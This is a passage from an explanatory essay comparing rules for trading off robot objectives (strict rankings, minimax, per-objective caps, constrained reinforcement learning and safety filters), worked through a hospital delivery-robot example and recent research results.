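A planner may generate thousands of possible motions, but when cost is measured on a continuous scale, the chance that two of them have exactly the same cost is, as Razzaq and colleagues put it, "vanishingly small". The top objective therefore decides almost every comparison, and the lower-ranked objectives have almost no effect. If a hospital ranked injury risk first and measured it to six decimal places, its robot would almost completely ignore delay and disturbance.

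The usual remedy is to treat options as tied on an objective if their scores differ by less than a set tolerance, called slack. With a slack of 0.10 on injury, Route D ties with B and is chosen because it is faster. The designer then has to decide how much added risk is too small to matter, which brings back some of the judgement that the ranking seemed to avoid.

Razzaq and colleagues built a planner that works this way and ran it 100 times in each of several simulated tests. In one test, the robot had to stay as far from obstacles as possible and, among equally safe paths, choose a short one. A standard planner that considered only the distance from obstacles found safe paths whose lengths varied widely. The new planner found equally safe paths that were nearly as short as possible.

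The next test had two corridors, one slightly wider and the other shorter. The team compared the new planner with weighted sums that gave clearance a weight of 1 and path length a weight of 0.01 or 0.05. At 0.01, path length counted for so little that the paths again varied widely in length. At 0.05, it counted for too much, and the robot tended to take the narrower corridor. The new planner consistently took the wider corridor by a short path. A weight between those two might have done better, but nobody would have known it in advance. The planner's mathematical guarantee covers only two objectives. With three or more, slack on the top objective can keep an option that eliminates the true optimum at the next step.

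Ties are more common when costs come in whole units. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a planner for teams of robots that move between points on a grid, and the total costs it reports are all whole numbers. Its example is a warehouse where human safety ranks above delivery time, and delivery time above energy use. Each robot first finds its own best path under the ranking. If two robots would collide, the planner tries barring one or the other from that spot at that moment, then finds that robot a new path.

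This search requires much less computation when the objectives are ranked. Other planners for several objectives usually compute a set of Pareto-optimal plans to choose from, whereas this one looks for a single plan. The time for each step grows linearly with the number of objectives, and the team tested the planner with up to ten objectives and up to 35 robots.

### Learning a ranking by trial and error

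A robot that learns from experience has to estimate how well its actions serve its objectives. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied how to do this with ranked objectives in 1998, and Skalse and colleagues extended the approach to modern learning algorithms in 2022. In one of their methods, the agent estimates each action's long-run reward on each objective. It keeps the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on the top objective, then narrows those down in the same way on the next objective, and so on.

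Skalse and colleagues proved that the method eventually learns the right behaviour if there are finitely many situations and actions, the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and the tolerance is smaller than any difference in value between two actions. A designer usually cannot know that difference beforehand. For the top two objectives, they also proved a limit on the damage from a tolerance that is too large. The eventual loss is at most

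*τ* / (1 − *γ*)

where *τ* is the tolerance and *γ* is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent counts later rewards. With *τ* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.99, the loss could be as large as 1, a hundred times the tolerance, because small concessions at each step can add up.

In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, the agents ranked safety first and the task second. One test used a large grid with some unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction a tenth of the time. The safest method was lexicographic, but it earned no reward. Two other lexicographic methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as two rival methods that put limits on risk. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, cars trained with every method collided about as often as a car acting at random, yet they still got better at reaching their destinations. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing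 gracefully, but I think such a car would be too dangerous to ride in. Ranking safety first requires the robot to be as safe as it can, but doesn't set a level of safety below which it should stop.

A strict ranking does not protect anyone during training, when the agent is still finding out what is dangerous. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training on recorded data alone. Their system first learns to minimise safety costs, then learns to earn reward with the same network. Because the second stage could make the network forget what it had learned about safety, it includes a penalty that grows while the safety cost is over a set limit. The method therefore combines a ranking with a cap on safety costs. They report fewer violations and better task performance than with methods that treat safety as a constraint throughout.

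Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, apply something close to null-space projection to the learning itself. For each objective, they calculate the change to the agent's behaviour that would improve that objective fastest. For a lower-ranked objective, the agent then makes the closest change to this one that, to a first approximation, doesn't make any higher-ranked objective worse. Sometimes no such change exists, or the agent gets stuck, so at each update the method also picks at random how far down the ranking to train.

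Qiu and colleagues tested the new method on a flat simulated map where the agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Two older lexicographic methods, one of them from Skalse and colleagues, scored 714 and 740 for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. The new method scored only 427 for the goal but met all three objectives. In a version with two goals, the agent switched to scoring higher on the other goal when the researchers swapped the goals' ranks. The map is far simpler than a hospital, but agents trained with the older methods hit the obstacle even though avoiding it ranked above reaching the goal. An auditor therefore has to test the robot's behaviour as well as read its ranking.

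### What a ranking protects

The main attraction of a strict ranking is that no gain in convenience can outweigh a loss of safety. A weighted sum allowed that when it sent the delivery robot into a curb to spare 15 metres of grass. A strict ranking also keeps protecting safety when objectives are added below it. If the hospital adds battery life and floor wear at the bottom of the list, the robot's choice between two routes with different injury scores stays the same. In a weighted sum, each new objective can outweigh injury, so someone has to check the old weights again. An operator who wants faster deliveries could also raise the weight on delay from 1 to 1.3 without many people noticing, whereas moving delay above injury in a strict ranking would be much harder to hide.

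Anyone can understand a ranking, including a patient or nurse who has never seen a cost function. An auditor can test it by giving the robot pairs of routes and checking that it always chooses the one with the lower injury score. If the robot takes Route B, the explanation is simply that B had the lowest injury risk.

Skalse and colleagues add that a designer may want a robot to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. Setting a limit on risk then requires a guess, and if the limit is too strict, no option will satisfy it. A ranking returns the best available option even when every option is bad, so planners for situations where the robot must break some rule often start from a ranking.

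### Who chooses the order

How well a ranking works depends on the order someone chooses. In August 2021, the robotics conference RO-MAN held a competition to design a helper robot for a household with a single mother, a teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. Four graduate students from the University of Toronto entered a robot called Jeeves, whose first priority was preventing harm to users, the robot and the environment. The organisers then polled 172 people, mostly from the United States.

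Most respondents liked how Jeeves protected the privacy of the people who owned things in the house. According to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), more of them "seemed to value privacy over physical safety", whereas the team had ranked physical safety above privacy. The organisers suggested that people may not have believed a home robot could hurt them, or may have been thinking of recent data breaches. They also warned that people in other countries might answer differently.

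This is weak evidence that people would accept an injury to keep a secret. The article gives no percentages for the comparison, and liking one design feature more than another is different from ranking two values in every possible case. It does show that people who might live with the robot did not take for granted an order that seemed obvious to its designers.

The weighted sum has the same difficulty, since somebody has to choose the weights. A ranking requires less information, because three objectives can be ordered in only six ways, and people can often say which of two things matters more without being able to say by how much. But a mistake in a ranking can do more harm. If a designer gives privacy slightly too much weight, the robot will make some poor choices when the options are close, whereas wrongly ranking privacy above safety will make it accept any risk of injury to avoid the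 smallest intrusion.

People can also agree on the order but disagree about what belongs in each category. Jeeves treated a gun as hazardous and would hand it only to the mother. One of the judges, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim, asked what should happen if an armed thief broke in and the daughter needed the gun to defend herself. Preventing harm would still be the first priority, but it would be unclear whether giving her the gun or withholding it would do more harm.

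About 60% of respondents disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices were always good. One asked what would happen if two parents disagreed.

A ranking can be less rigid if it depends on the situation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a fixed order, with norm violations above ordinary reward, but *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work by Wray and others in which the order changes with the robot's circumstances. A family could put privacy first in the bathroom and physical safety first in the kitchen. Somebody would still have to decide whether privacy or safety comes first when the baby falls in the bathroom.

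## The view that the worst-served objective comes first

The minimax rule gives priority to whichever objective is served worst, so no objective needs a permanent rank. A family that cannot agree whether privacy outranks safety might still agree that the robot should not serve either one very badly.

### Choosing by the largest cost

With equal weights, the largest costs of the hospital's four routes are:

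| Route | Largest cost | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | Injury |
| B | 0.90 | Delay |
| C | 0.25 | All three |
| D | 0.50 | Delay |

The largest cost is smallest on Route C, so the robot takes the route that no weighted sum or strict ranking can select.

Route C's worst score is 0.05 lower than Route A's, but C takes 8 minutes instead of 4 and has a disturbance score of 0.25 instead of 0.10. The robot would choose C even if A were as fast as possible and disturbed nobody, because A's injury score would still be 0.30.

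Looking only at the largest cost causes trouble when routes tie. Suppose the hospital opens Route F, with costs of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10. F is as safe as C and better on everything else, but both have a largest cost of 0.25, so the plain rule treats them as equal. Wilde and colleagues prevent this by adding a small multiple of the ordinary total:

cost(*r*) = largest *wᵢcᵢ*(*r*) + *ρ* × (*c*₁(*r*) + *c*₂(*r*) + *c*₃(*r*))

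With equal weights of 1 and *ρ* = 0.001, Route C scores 0.25075 and F scores 0.25045, so the robot takes F, which has the lower score. The number *ρ* has to stay small. Among the original four routes, any *ρ* above 1/6 would make the robot take A instead of C, because the difference in their total costs, multiplied by *ρ*, would then exceed the difference in their largest costs.

*Leximin* breaks ties differently. The robot lists each route's costs from largest to smallest, compares the largest, and moves to the second-largest only if the largest are equal. Suppose two routes have costs (0.25, 0.24, 0.00) and (0.25, 0.15, 0.15). With the small extra term, the robot chooses the first route because its total cost is lower. With leximin, it chooses the second because its second-largest cost is only 0.15. Despite its name, leximin orders costs by size and not by a ranking of objectives fixed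 beforehand, so delay may head the list for one route and injury for the next.

### Every compromise is within reach

If a designer prefers some other Pareto-optimal route and none of its costs is zero, they can give it the smallest weighted maximum by setting each objective's weight to 1 divided by the route's cost on that objective. For Route D, the weights are 1/0.18, 1/0.50 and 1/0.30, so each of D's weighted costs equals 1. Another route could match or beat that only by doing at least as well as D on every objective, and no other route does. With these weights, the largest weighted costs are 1.67 for A, 1.80 for B and 1.39 for C.

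Wilde and colleagues tested how much this flexibility adds in practice. They gave the weighted sum and the weighted maximum 200 random sets of weights each and counted the clearly different plans each produced. When a robot had to take a short path past two obstacles without going too near them, the weighted maximum found 17 different plans and the weighted sum found 9. On a map of 1,000 points, the counts were 40 and 11 when closeness to obstacles was added up along the path, and 10 and 6 when only the closest approach mattered. For a car sharing a three-lane road with a human driver, they were 29 and 22.

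More solutions give a designer more compromises to ask for, but the tests don't show that people would want the extra ones. Wilde and colleagues say finding suitable weights is still a challenge. Razzaq and colleagues also point out that each set of weights produces only one plan, so a designer who wants to see all the compromises has to run the planner repeatedly.

How hard the plan is to compute depends on the kind of planning. When the robot can vary its motion smoothly, the planner can set a ceiling *t*, require every weighted cost to stay at or below it, and make *t* as low as possible. Wilde and colleagues find this no harder in principle than minimising a weighted sum. But they prove the problem NP-hard on a map of separate points joined by corridors, so with any known method that solves every case, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the map.

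An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the best path to each junction, but a minimax search cannot, because the rest of the route can change which path is best. Suppose two paths reach a junction with delay and disturbance values of (4, 0) and (3, 3). The second looks better, since its largest value is 3. But if the remaining corridor adds (0, 4), the totals become (4, 4) and (3, 7), and the first path is better. The search therefore has to keep every path to a junction unless another path there is at least as good on both objectives and better on one.

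Wilde and colleagues limit the number of paths the search may keep at each point. On maps of 2,000 points, keeping 50 gave almost optimal results but took about 250 times as long as an ordinary search, though still under 3 seconds. Using an estimate of the remaining distance cut the time to under half a second.

Kalavadia and colleagues have since found a faster method. Their planner starts with a complete path, then repeatedly removes a stretch and reconnects the ends with an ordinary weighted-sum search, using new weights each time. This often works because a path in a dent of the overall Pareto front can consist of stretches that are not in dents of their own Pareto fronts. On large maps, the average time fell from 41.4 seconds to 9.1 with two objectives and from 84.5 seconds to 6.9 with three. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, it fell from more than 17 minutes to 2.7 seconds. In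 these three tests, the largest weighted cost averaged 0.7% to 2.7% above the optimum.

They also prove a limit on how badly a weighted sum can do by minimax standards. With *n* objectives and the same weights, the option it chooses has a largest weighted cost at most *n* times the smallest achievable. In the hospital example, route A's largest cost, 0.30, cannot exceed its total of 0.45. That total cannot exceed C's total of 0.75, because the weighted sum chose A, and C's total cannot exceed three times C's largest cost of 0.25. Here A's largest cost is only 1.2 times C's, which is the minimum, so a hospital that cares about the worst-served objective loses fairly little by using the weighted sum.

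### From the worst-off person to the worst-served objective

The best-known ethical argument for attending to the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls argued that a society's economic inequalities are just only if they benefit its least advantaged members. He thought that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position. Rawls also objected that adding up welfare treats separate people as if they were parts of one person. I can reasonably accept a painful operation for my own later health, but my later health does not compensate somebody else for pain.

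Rawls's objection to adding concerns gains and losses to different people, and a robot's objectives are not people. If one patient bears the injury risk, the wait and the disturbance, that patient could sensibly accept more of one for less of another, and the objection does not apply. Rawls's argument applies better when these burdens fall on different people. In the hospital, injury risk falls mainly on people in the corridor, delay on the patient waiting for medicine, and disturbance on patients asleep along the way. Even then, an objective can represent one person or forty, and the minimax rule treats both the same unless the scores reflect how many people are affected.

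A more practical argument for minimax is that listing an objective twice doesn't change the result. If two departments both submit disturbance to patients under different names, a weighted sum counts it twice, but the largest term stays the same. Researchers in AI alignment have also considered minimax for cases where a designer has several candidate objectives and doesn't know which is right. If doing nothing scores zero under each candidate, the machine acts only when the expected score is at least zero under all of them. This caution paralyzes the machine if the list contains both an objective and its opposite.

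Some evidence suggests that people think this way when they choose for others. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests, after seeing how much each guest would enjoy each option. In one example, the first drink gave the guests 5 and 8 points of enjoyment and the second gave them 4 and 11. Maximin, the version of the rule for benefits, selects the first drink, while maximising the total selects the second. Maximin described participants' choices best, although they were also consistent with maximising the total. Participants tended to move towards maximising the total when told they were players in the task themselves.

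The experiment concerned two people and small pleasures, with no risk of injury. It also measured what people choose, which may not be what they ought to choose. It supports minimax more strongly for a robot serving a household than for one balancing speed against safety.

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding, replied to Rawls in a 1975 article. In one of his examples, a person who always avoids the worst possible outcome must turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. This example applies minimax across states of the world, not across objectives.

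Another of Harsanyi's examples does apply to objectives. Two people have pneumonia, and the available antibiotic is enough to treat only one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other also has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. A rule that puts the worst-off first gives the drug to the person with cancer, however small the benefit. According to Gates and colleagues' summary of the article, Harsanyi favoured something close to maximising the total.

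Rawls had already written in 1974 that maximin was meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. A robot choosing a corridor is making a small-scale decision, so an engineer who wants to use minimax there needs an argument other than Rawls's authority. (How the rule would treat the victims of a crash is a separate matter, for cases where every option does harm.)

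### How the scale affects the choice

Minimax compares an injury score of 0.30 directly with a delay score of 0.25, so its choice depends on where each scale starts and ends. Suppose the hospital decides that the injury risk it set as the worst acceptable is far too high, and moves that end of the scale to a third of its former distance from the best value. All the injury scores triple. The largest scores become 0.90 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.75 for C and 0.54 for D, so the robot now takes D. The medicine arrives in 13 minutes instead of 8, even though the corridors are no more dangerous.

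Multiplying the injury scores by other numbers can produce any of the four routes:

| Injury scores multiplied by | Minimax choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.83 | A |
| Between 0.83 and 2 | C |
| Between 2 and 5 | D |
| More than 5 | B |

The choice of Route C therefore depends on the hospital having set the injury scale roughly right. A weighted sum with equal weights switches only once over the same range, from A to B at 4.25. This shows that "treat the objectives equally" is not a neutral instruction, but it doesn't show that adding is safer in general, since other sets of routes would give different results.

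The two rules are sensitive to different scoring mistakes. If the hospital adds 0.10 to every delay score, all the weighted totals rise by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Under minimax, however, C's largest cost rises to 0.35 while A's stays at 0.30, so the robot switches to A. If the hospital instead squares every score, the order of the largest costs stays the same, but the weighted sum may choose a different option. To use a weighted sum, a designer has to know how serious a change in each objective is, while minimax requires knowing which levels are equally serious, such as which delay is as bad as a given injury risk. Nurses may find it easier to compare levels, but someone has to ask for that comparison for each objective.

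### When no route can serve an objective

The problem in Harsanyi's example of the patient with cancer can also arise with objectives. Suppose the hospital adds privacy to the list, and the robot's camera can see into open rooms along every route. The privacy scores are 0.93 for A, 0.92 for B, 0.94 for C and 0.95 for D. Privacy is now the worst-served objective on every route, so it alone determines the choice. The robot takes Route B and delivers the medicine after 21 minutes, to improve a very poor privacy score by 0.01 over Route A.

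Leximin helps only if every option serves the hopeless objective equally badly. If all four privacy scores were 0.95, leximin would compare the second-worst scores and choose C. If the privacy scores differed by even 0.01, it would still choose B.

The hospital could instead measure each cost from the best that any available route achieves. *Divide and Learn* (2026) gives this form of the weighted maximum, which judges each option by its largest weighted distance from a reference point, typically the ideal. Privacy then contributes at most 0.03, because the best level any route achieves is 0.92. Routes A and C tie, each with a largest shortfall of 0.20, and either method of breaking ties selects A. Privacy no longer determines the choice, but Route C is no longer selected either, since moving the zero points changes which levels count as equally bad. Another drawback is that if every route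 is dangerous, the measure reflects only how much more dangerous each is than the safest.

### Softer versions of minimax

A soft version of this rule emphasizes bad scores without ignoring the rest. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) places the weighted sum and the weighted maximum at opposite ends of one family of rules. In the simplest case, with equal weights, the robot raises each cost to a power *p* and adds the results. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. As *p* grows, the largest cost increasingly determines the total, and in the limit the rule becomes minimax.

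With the hospital's original three objectives and *p* = 2, the robot still takes Route A. It switches to C only once *p* rises slightly above 6, so a mild curve doesn't produce the minimax choice here. With the privacy scores added and *p* = 7, the totals are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for C, 0.71 for D and 1.04 for B. The robot no longer accepts B's very long delay for a tiny gain in privacy. Privacy still decides between A and C because their privacy costs, 0.93 and 0.94, are much larger than their other costs.

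AI safety researchers have designed similar rules, called *soft maximin*, for agents that learn from rewards and can gain as well as lose on each objective. One version converts a score *X* into

1 − *e*^(−*X*)

and adds up the results. A loss of 1 becomes −1.72 and a loss of 3 becomes −19.1, while a gain, however large, never counts for more than 1. No gain on a single objective can therefore make up for a loss of 1 on another. A different version keeps this curve for losses but converts a gain of *X* into the logarithm of 1 + *X*, which grows slowly without limit. A gain of about 4.6 then makes up for a loss of 1, but making up for a loss of 3 takes a gain of nearly 200 million. On paper this second curve allows any trade, though in practice it forbids many of them.

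Researchers have compared these curves in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to move between a square with food and a square with drink, and each ran down while the agent collected the other. An agent that simply added its rewards settled on one and let the other run down. Agents with either curve moved back and forth between the two.

The curves led to different behavior when the researchers added a square with gold and raised the gold's value in stages to sixteen times its original level. The agent whose gains could never count for more than 1 spent about 40 of its last 5,000 steps on that square, and past a certain point it visited less often as the gold became more valuable. The agent with logarithmic gains spent more than six times as long there and collected slightly less food and drink. A designer who doesn't want a robot to pass up large benefits would prefer the logarithm,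 but these worlds had only a few squares, and the results depend on how the researchers scaled the rewards.

### Learning to meet both of two objectives

Another line of research trains a robot on the worse of two results directly. It builds on *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory for working out whether a system can reach a target or stay out of danger from its present state. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, consider a robot that must reach a goal and never enter a hazard, even afterwards. Here higher scores are better. The robot's score for a whole trip is the smaller of two numbers:

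- its goal score at the best moment of the trip
- its safety score at the worst moment of the trip

If the scores for reaching the goal and avoiding the hazard are zero at the edge of each region, the lower score is positive only if the robot has done both. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a robot can earn a high total by doing very well on one objective and failing the other.

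The robot learns this score in two stages. It first estimates, from each position, how safe it could remain if safety were all that mattered. It then treats the goal as reached only to the extent that it can stay safe afterwards. Without this correction, a simulated aircraft could reach the right airspace at an angle that made a later crash unavoidable. The robot must also store its best goal score and worst safety score so far, because the right action can depend on whether it has already reached the goal.

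Sharpless and colleagues compared their method with ten others, using simulated aircraft, legged robots and navigation tasks. Some tasks combined a goal with a hazard, and others required reaching two separate goals. Their method came first or second in every task. Most of the other methods often achieved one objective, but few often achieved both. When the team added random disturbances to one of the legged robots, their method still led at moderate levels. At the highest level, all the methods did equally badly on the goal-and-hazard task.

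This is good evidence for training on the worse result when success means meeting both objectives. It is less relevant to the hospital's choice between C and A, where no fixed standard separates success from failure. A fixed standard also makes the choice of units matter less. If a designer measures the distance to a hazard in centimetres instead of metres, the score changes size but keeps its sign, so the same trips count as successes. The units still affect which objective the robot chooses to improve further.

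Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, extend the method to many goals and safety rules and test it on herding and delivery tasks with real drones and a four-legged robot. They point out that a robot may be able to reach a goal, and able to avoid a hazard, without being able to do both on the same trip. The planner therefore generally has to consider combinations of goals, which requires 7 linked calculations for 3 goals and 1,023 for 10.

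*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that the two-objective results still hold when an opponent, or the worst possible disturbance, works against the system. The controller then maximises the worse of two objectives under the worst conditions, which combines the two meanings of minimax. One application is a drug that must reach an effective total exposure in the blood without ever reaching a toxic concentration in the kidneys, even after the treatment has worked.

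### Minimax gates

Engineers can also use the worst score as a veto. The phrase *minimax gate* has no settled definition, but a natural meaning is a check that lets an action through only if its worst score on any objective is acceptable. In the hospital example, a gate with a limit of 0.35 admits Routes A and C and rejects B and D. It rejects B, the safest of the four routes, because B's delay score is 0.90 and the gate applies the same limit to delay as to injury.

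A gate does not rank the actions that pass. If A and C both pass, a weighted sum with equal weights selects A, while the minimax rule selects C. As the hospital lowers the gate's limit, C is the last route to pass because its largest cost is smaller than that of any other route. If the limit is below 0.25, no route passes, and the robot needs another instruction, such as to stop and call for help.

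A recent planner shows why an engineer might add a veto to a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) describes a home robot that takes instructions through a language model. Before planning, the model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 on three risks: that it is ambiguous, refers to something that isn't in the home, or contradicts the robot's map. The system adds the scores using weights of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, respectively. The robot carries out the instruction if the total is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if it is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses if it is higher.

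Suppose someone sends the robot to a piano in a home that has none. If the risk of a missing object is 0.9 and the other two risks are zero, the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the robot would only ask for clarification. To prevent this, Sobczak and colleagues check each risk against its own ceiling first, and the robot refuses immediately if the risk of a missing object is above 0.80.

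The weights would cause an even worse error with the other two risks. An instruction with the maximum ambiguity score of 1 and no other risk averages 0.30, so without a ceiling the robot would carry it out. The same is true of an instruction that flatly contradicts the map. On a test set of 206 instructions, the complete system was substantially better than conventional language-model planners at detecting ambiguity and rejecting contradictions. Some of that improvement may come from scoring the risks separately before planning rather than from the ceilings.

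Sobczak and colleagues set the ceilings at 0.40 for ambiguity, 0.80 for a missing object and 0.85 for a contradiction. When ambiguity exceeds its ceiling, the robot asks for clarification instead of refusing. A single ceiling of 0.80 would have allowed an instruction with an ambiguity score of 0.75. The instruction's weighted average risk would be only 0.225 if the other risks were zero, and the robot would set off for one of several chairs without asking which one the person meant.

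## The view that each objective needs a limit and the rest can be traded

The household robot that Sobczak and colleagues built has a separate ceiling for each risk. The same idea can serve as a complete rule for choosing. The designer caps the objectives that need protection, the robot discards every option that exceeds a cap, and it trades freely among the rest. If the hospital caps injury at 0.20 and wants fast deliveries, the rule is:

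minimise delay(*r*), subject to injury(*r*) ≤ 0.20

Routes A and C exceed the cap. Of the two that remain, D takes 13 minutes and B takes 21, so the robot chooses D. Adding delay and disturbance with equal weights would also favor D, with a total of 0.80 against 1.00 for B.

By moving this one cap, the hospital can get any of the four routes:

| Injury cap | Fastest permitted route |
|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.17 | B |
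| 0.18 to 0.24 | D |
| 0.25 to 0.29 | C |
| 0.30 or more | A |

Setting limits can therefore select route C, which no weighted sum can select, and it can select any other Pareto-optimal option too. The designer caps every objective but one at its level for that option, then minimises the remaining objective. Any other option that did as well would have to match the chosen one on every objective, because otherwise it would dominate an option that is Pareto-optimal.

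Going further below a cap does not improve a route's ranking under the plain rule. If two routes both took 13 minutes, with injury scores of 0.18 and 0.12, they would rank equally, although the second dominates the first. As with minimax, the designer needs a tie-break for such cases.

### Caps on an average

Robots that learn from rewards usually get their limits from a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions in which each action earns a reward and changes the situation with some probability. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits the constrained version to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. It adds one or more costs, each with a limit. The robot looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total costs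 stay within the limits.

The common way to find that policy is to turn each cap into a price. During training, the robot's reward becomes

reward − *λ* × cost

where *λ* is a number called the *Lagrange multiplier*. The training then goes round a loop:

1. Improve the policy for the current value of *λ*.
2. Measure the policy's expected cost.
3. Raise *λ* if the cost is over the limit, and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero.
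4. Repeat until the cost settles at or below the limit.

Kushwaha and colleagues describe *λ* as the "price" of violating the constraint. It works like a weight in a weighted sum, except that the designer chooses the limit and training finds *λ*.

Suppose the hospital caps the *average* injury score at 0.20 and wants the lowest average delay. The robot minimises delay + *λ* × injury. It prefers Route A, which is over the cap, when *λ* is below 3.75, and Route D, which is well under the cap, when *λ* is between 3.75 and 5. The best policy mixes the two, taking Route A on one trip in six and Route D on the other five. This brings the average injury score to exactly 0.20 and the average journey to 11.5 minutes instead of 13. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy for a constrained process may have to randomise like this.

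With a multiplier of 3.75, the hospital accepts 45 seconds of delay for each hundredth of injury. *CLAUSE* (2025), which deals with AI systems that search networks of facts, states the general result that, at the optimum, the multiplier equals the gain from loosening the cap by one unit. If the hospital raises its cap to 0.21, the average journey becomes 45 seconds shorter. If it lowers the cap to 0.15, the robot has to mix B with D, and the delay accepted rises to a minute per hundredth.

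A cap on an average therefore implies an exchange rate, just as a weight does. When circumstances change, such as when a corridor closes, a weighted sum keeps the same exchange rate and may allow more injury, while a cap keeps the same injury limit and changes the exchange rate. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for self-driving cars, uses a separate multiplier, which acts as the exchange rate, for each situation. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of the limit, and infinite where no action can meet the limit.

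*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that, with unlimited data, this method is guaranteed to find the best policy within the caps. Actual training is less steady. Suppose *λ* starts at 3.6 and moves each round by ten times the amount that injury is over or under the cap. The robot takes Route A, so *λ* jumps to 4.6. It then takes D for five rounds while *λ* falls back to 3.6, and the cycle repeats. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that such swings make agents break their limits during training. To reduce these swings, they make *λ* respond to the current violation and to how fast the limited quantity is changing, as well as to past violations.

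A large test suggests that this remedy doesn't always help. For *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. They compared the ordinary update, a version of the newer one, and a fixed multiplier chosen from earlier runs, each with two cost limits. No method was consistently best. In 18 of the 48 combinations of task, limit and method, the average cost at the end of training was still over the limit, usually by a modest amount. Results also varied so much between runs that a method could meet the limit on average while individual runs exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

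Even with better training, the limit would still apply only to the average over many trips. The perfect policy for the hospital still takes Route A, with its injury score of 0.30, on one trip in six, and the people in the corridor that day are no safer because of the other five trips. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) make the same point about the whole family of methods in *Safe Score Matching*. Some limits make no sense as averages. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware.

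Li and colleagues therefore judge each run by its worst moment. If the robot can still stay within the limit indefinitely, it pursues reward using only actions that keep this possible. If it can't, it tries to minimize the worst violation. In simulations of drones and a fighter jet, their method did best or nearly best at the tasks and seldom mistook an unsafe situation for a safe one, while the method based on a multiplier behaved unsafely more often. But the robot has to learn which situations are safe, and its estimates can be wrong, so Li and colleagues test the trained policy's safety and don't claim to guarantee it.

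### Filters that step in at the edge

A *safety filter* can also enforce a cap at every moment, without changing the planner. It sits between the planner and the motors. It passes a command unchanged if the command keeps the robot in a safe set of states, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does.

Many filters define the safe set with a *control barrier function*, a quantity *h* that is zero or more exactly when the robot is safe. As *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) sets out for robot arms, the filter permits only commands for which

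rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive constant. Suppose the hospital's robot must stay at least half a metre from a patient who is standing still, so *h* is the distance minus 0.5, and *α* is 1 per second. At 3 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2.5 metres per second. If the planner asks for 1 metre per second, the filter does nothing until the robot is 1.5 metres away. From there the permitted speed shrinks with the distance, to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre and to zero at half a metre. The robot slows down smoothly and never crosses the line.

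This is a guarantee for every moment, not for an average. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) proves that a system with a three-barrier filter stays in its safe set at all later times if it starts there. Such proofs require the robot to move as the model predicts and a permitted command to always be available. If the engineer lets the filter relax its condition when no permitted command exists, the guarantee ends at that point.

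Distance alone is also a poor measure of safety. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may be well clear of an obstacle but too fast or too badly angled to avoid it. Derajić trains neural networks to estimate the states from which the robot can still escape. The estimate starts from the distance to the obstacles and can only subtract from it, so the states it classes as safe never include an obstacle the robot has detected, however badly the network errs. They could still include a state from which a crash is unavoidable. In simulations and on real ground and flying robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than methods based on geometry or designed by hand.

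In the single-robot experiment in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the filter looks for a safe sequence of commands that ends with the robot at a standstill. The robot can then stay stopped, so a safe command always exists. This works if standing still is safe, but it isn't in a corridor full of moving stretchers.

### Thresholds in a fixed order

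*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* combines caps with a ranking. The designer ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold beyond which improvement stops counting. When lower scores are better, the rule raises any score below its threshold to the threshold, then applies the strict ranking. If the hospital ranks injury first with a threshold of 0.20, B and D both count as 0.20, so they tie on injury and D wins on delay.

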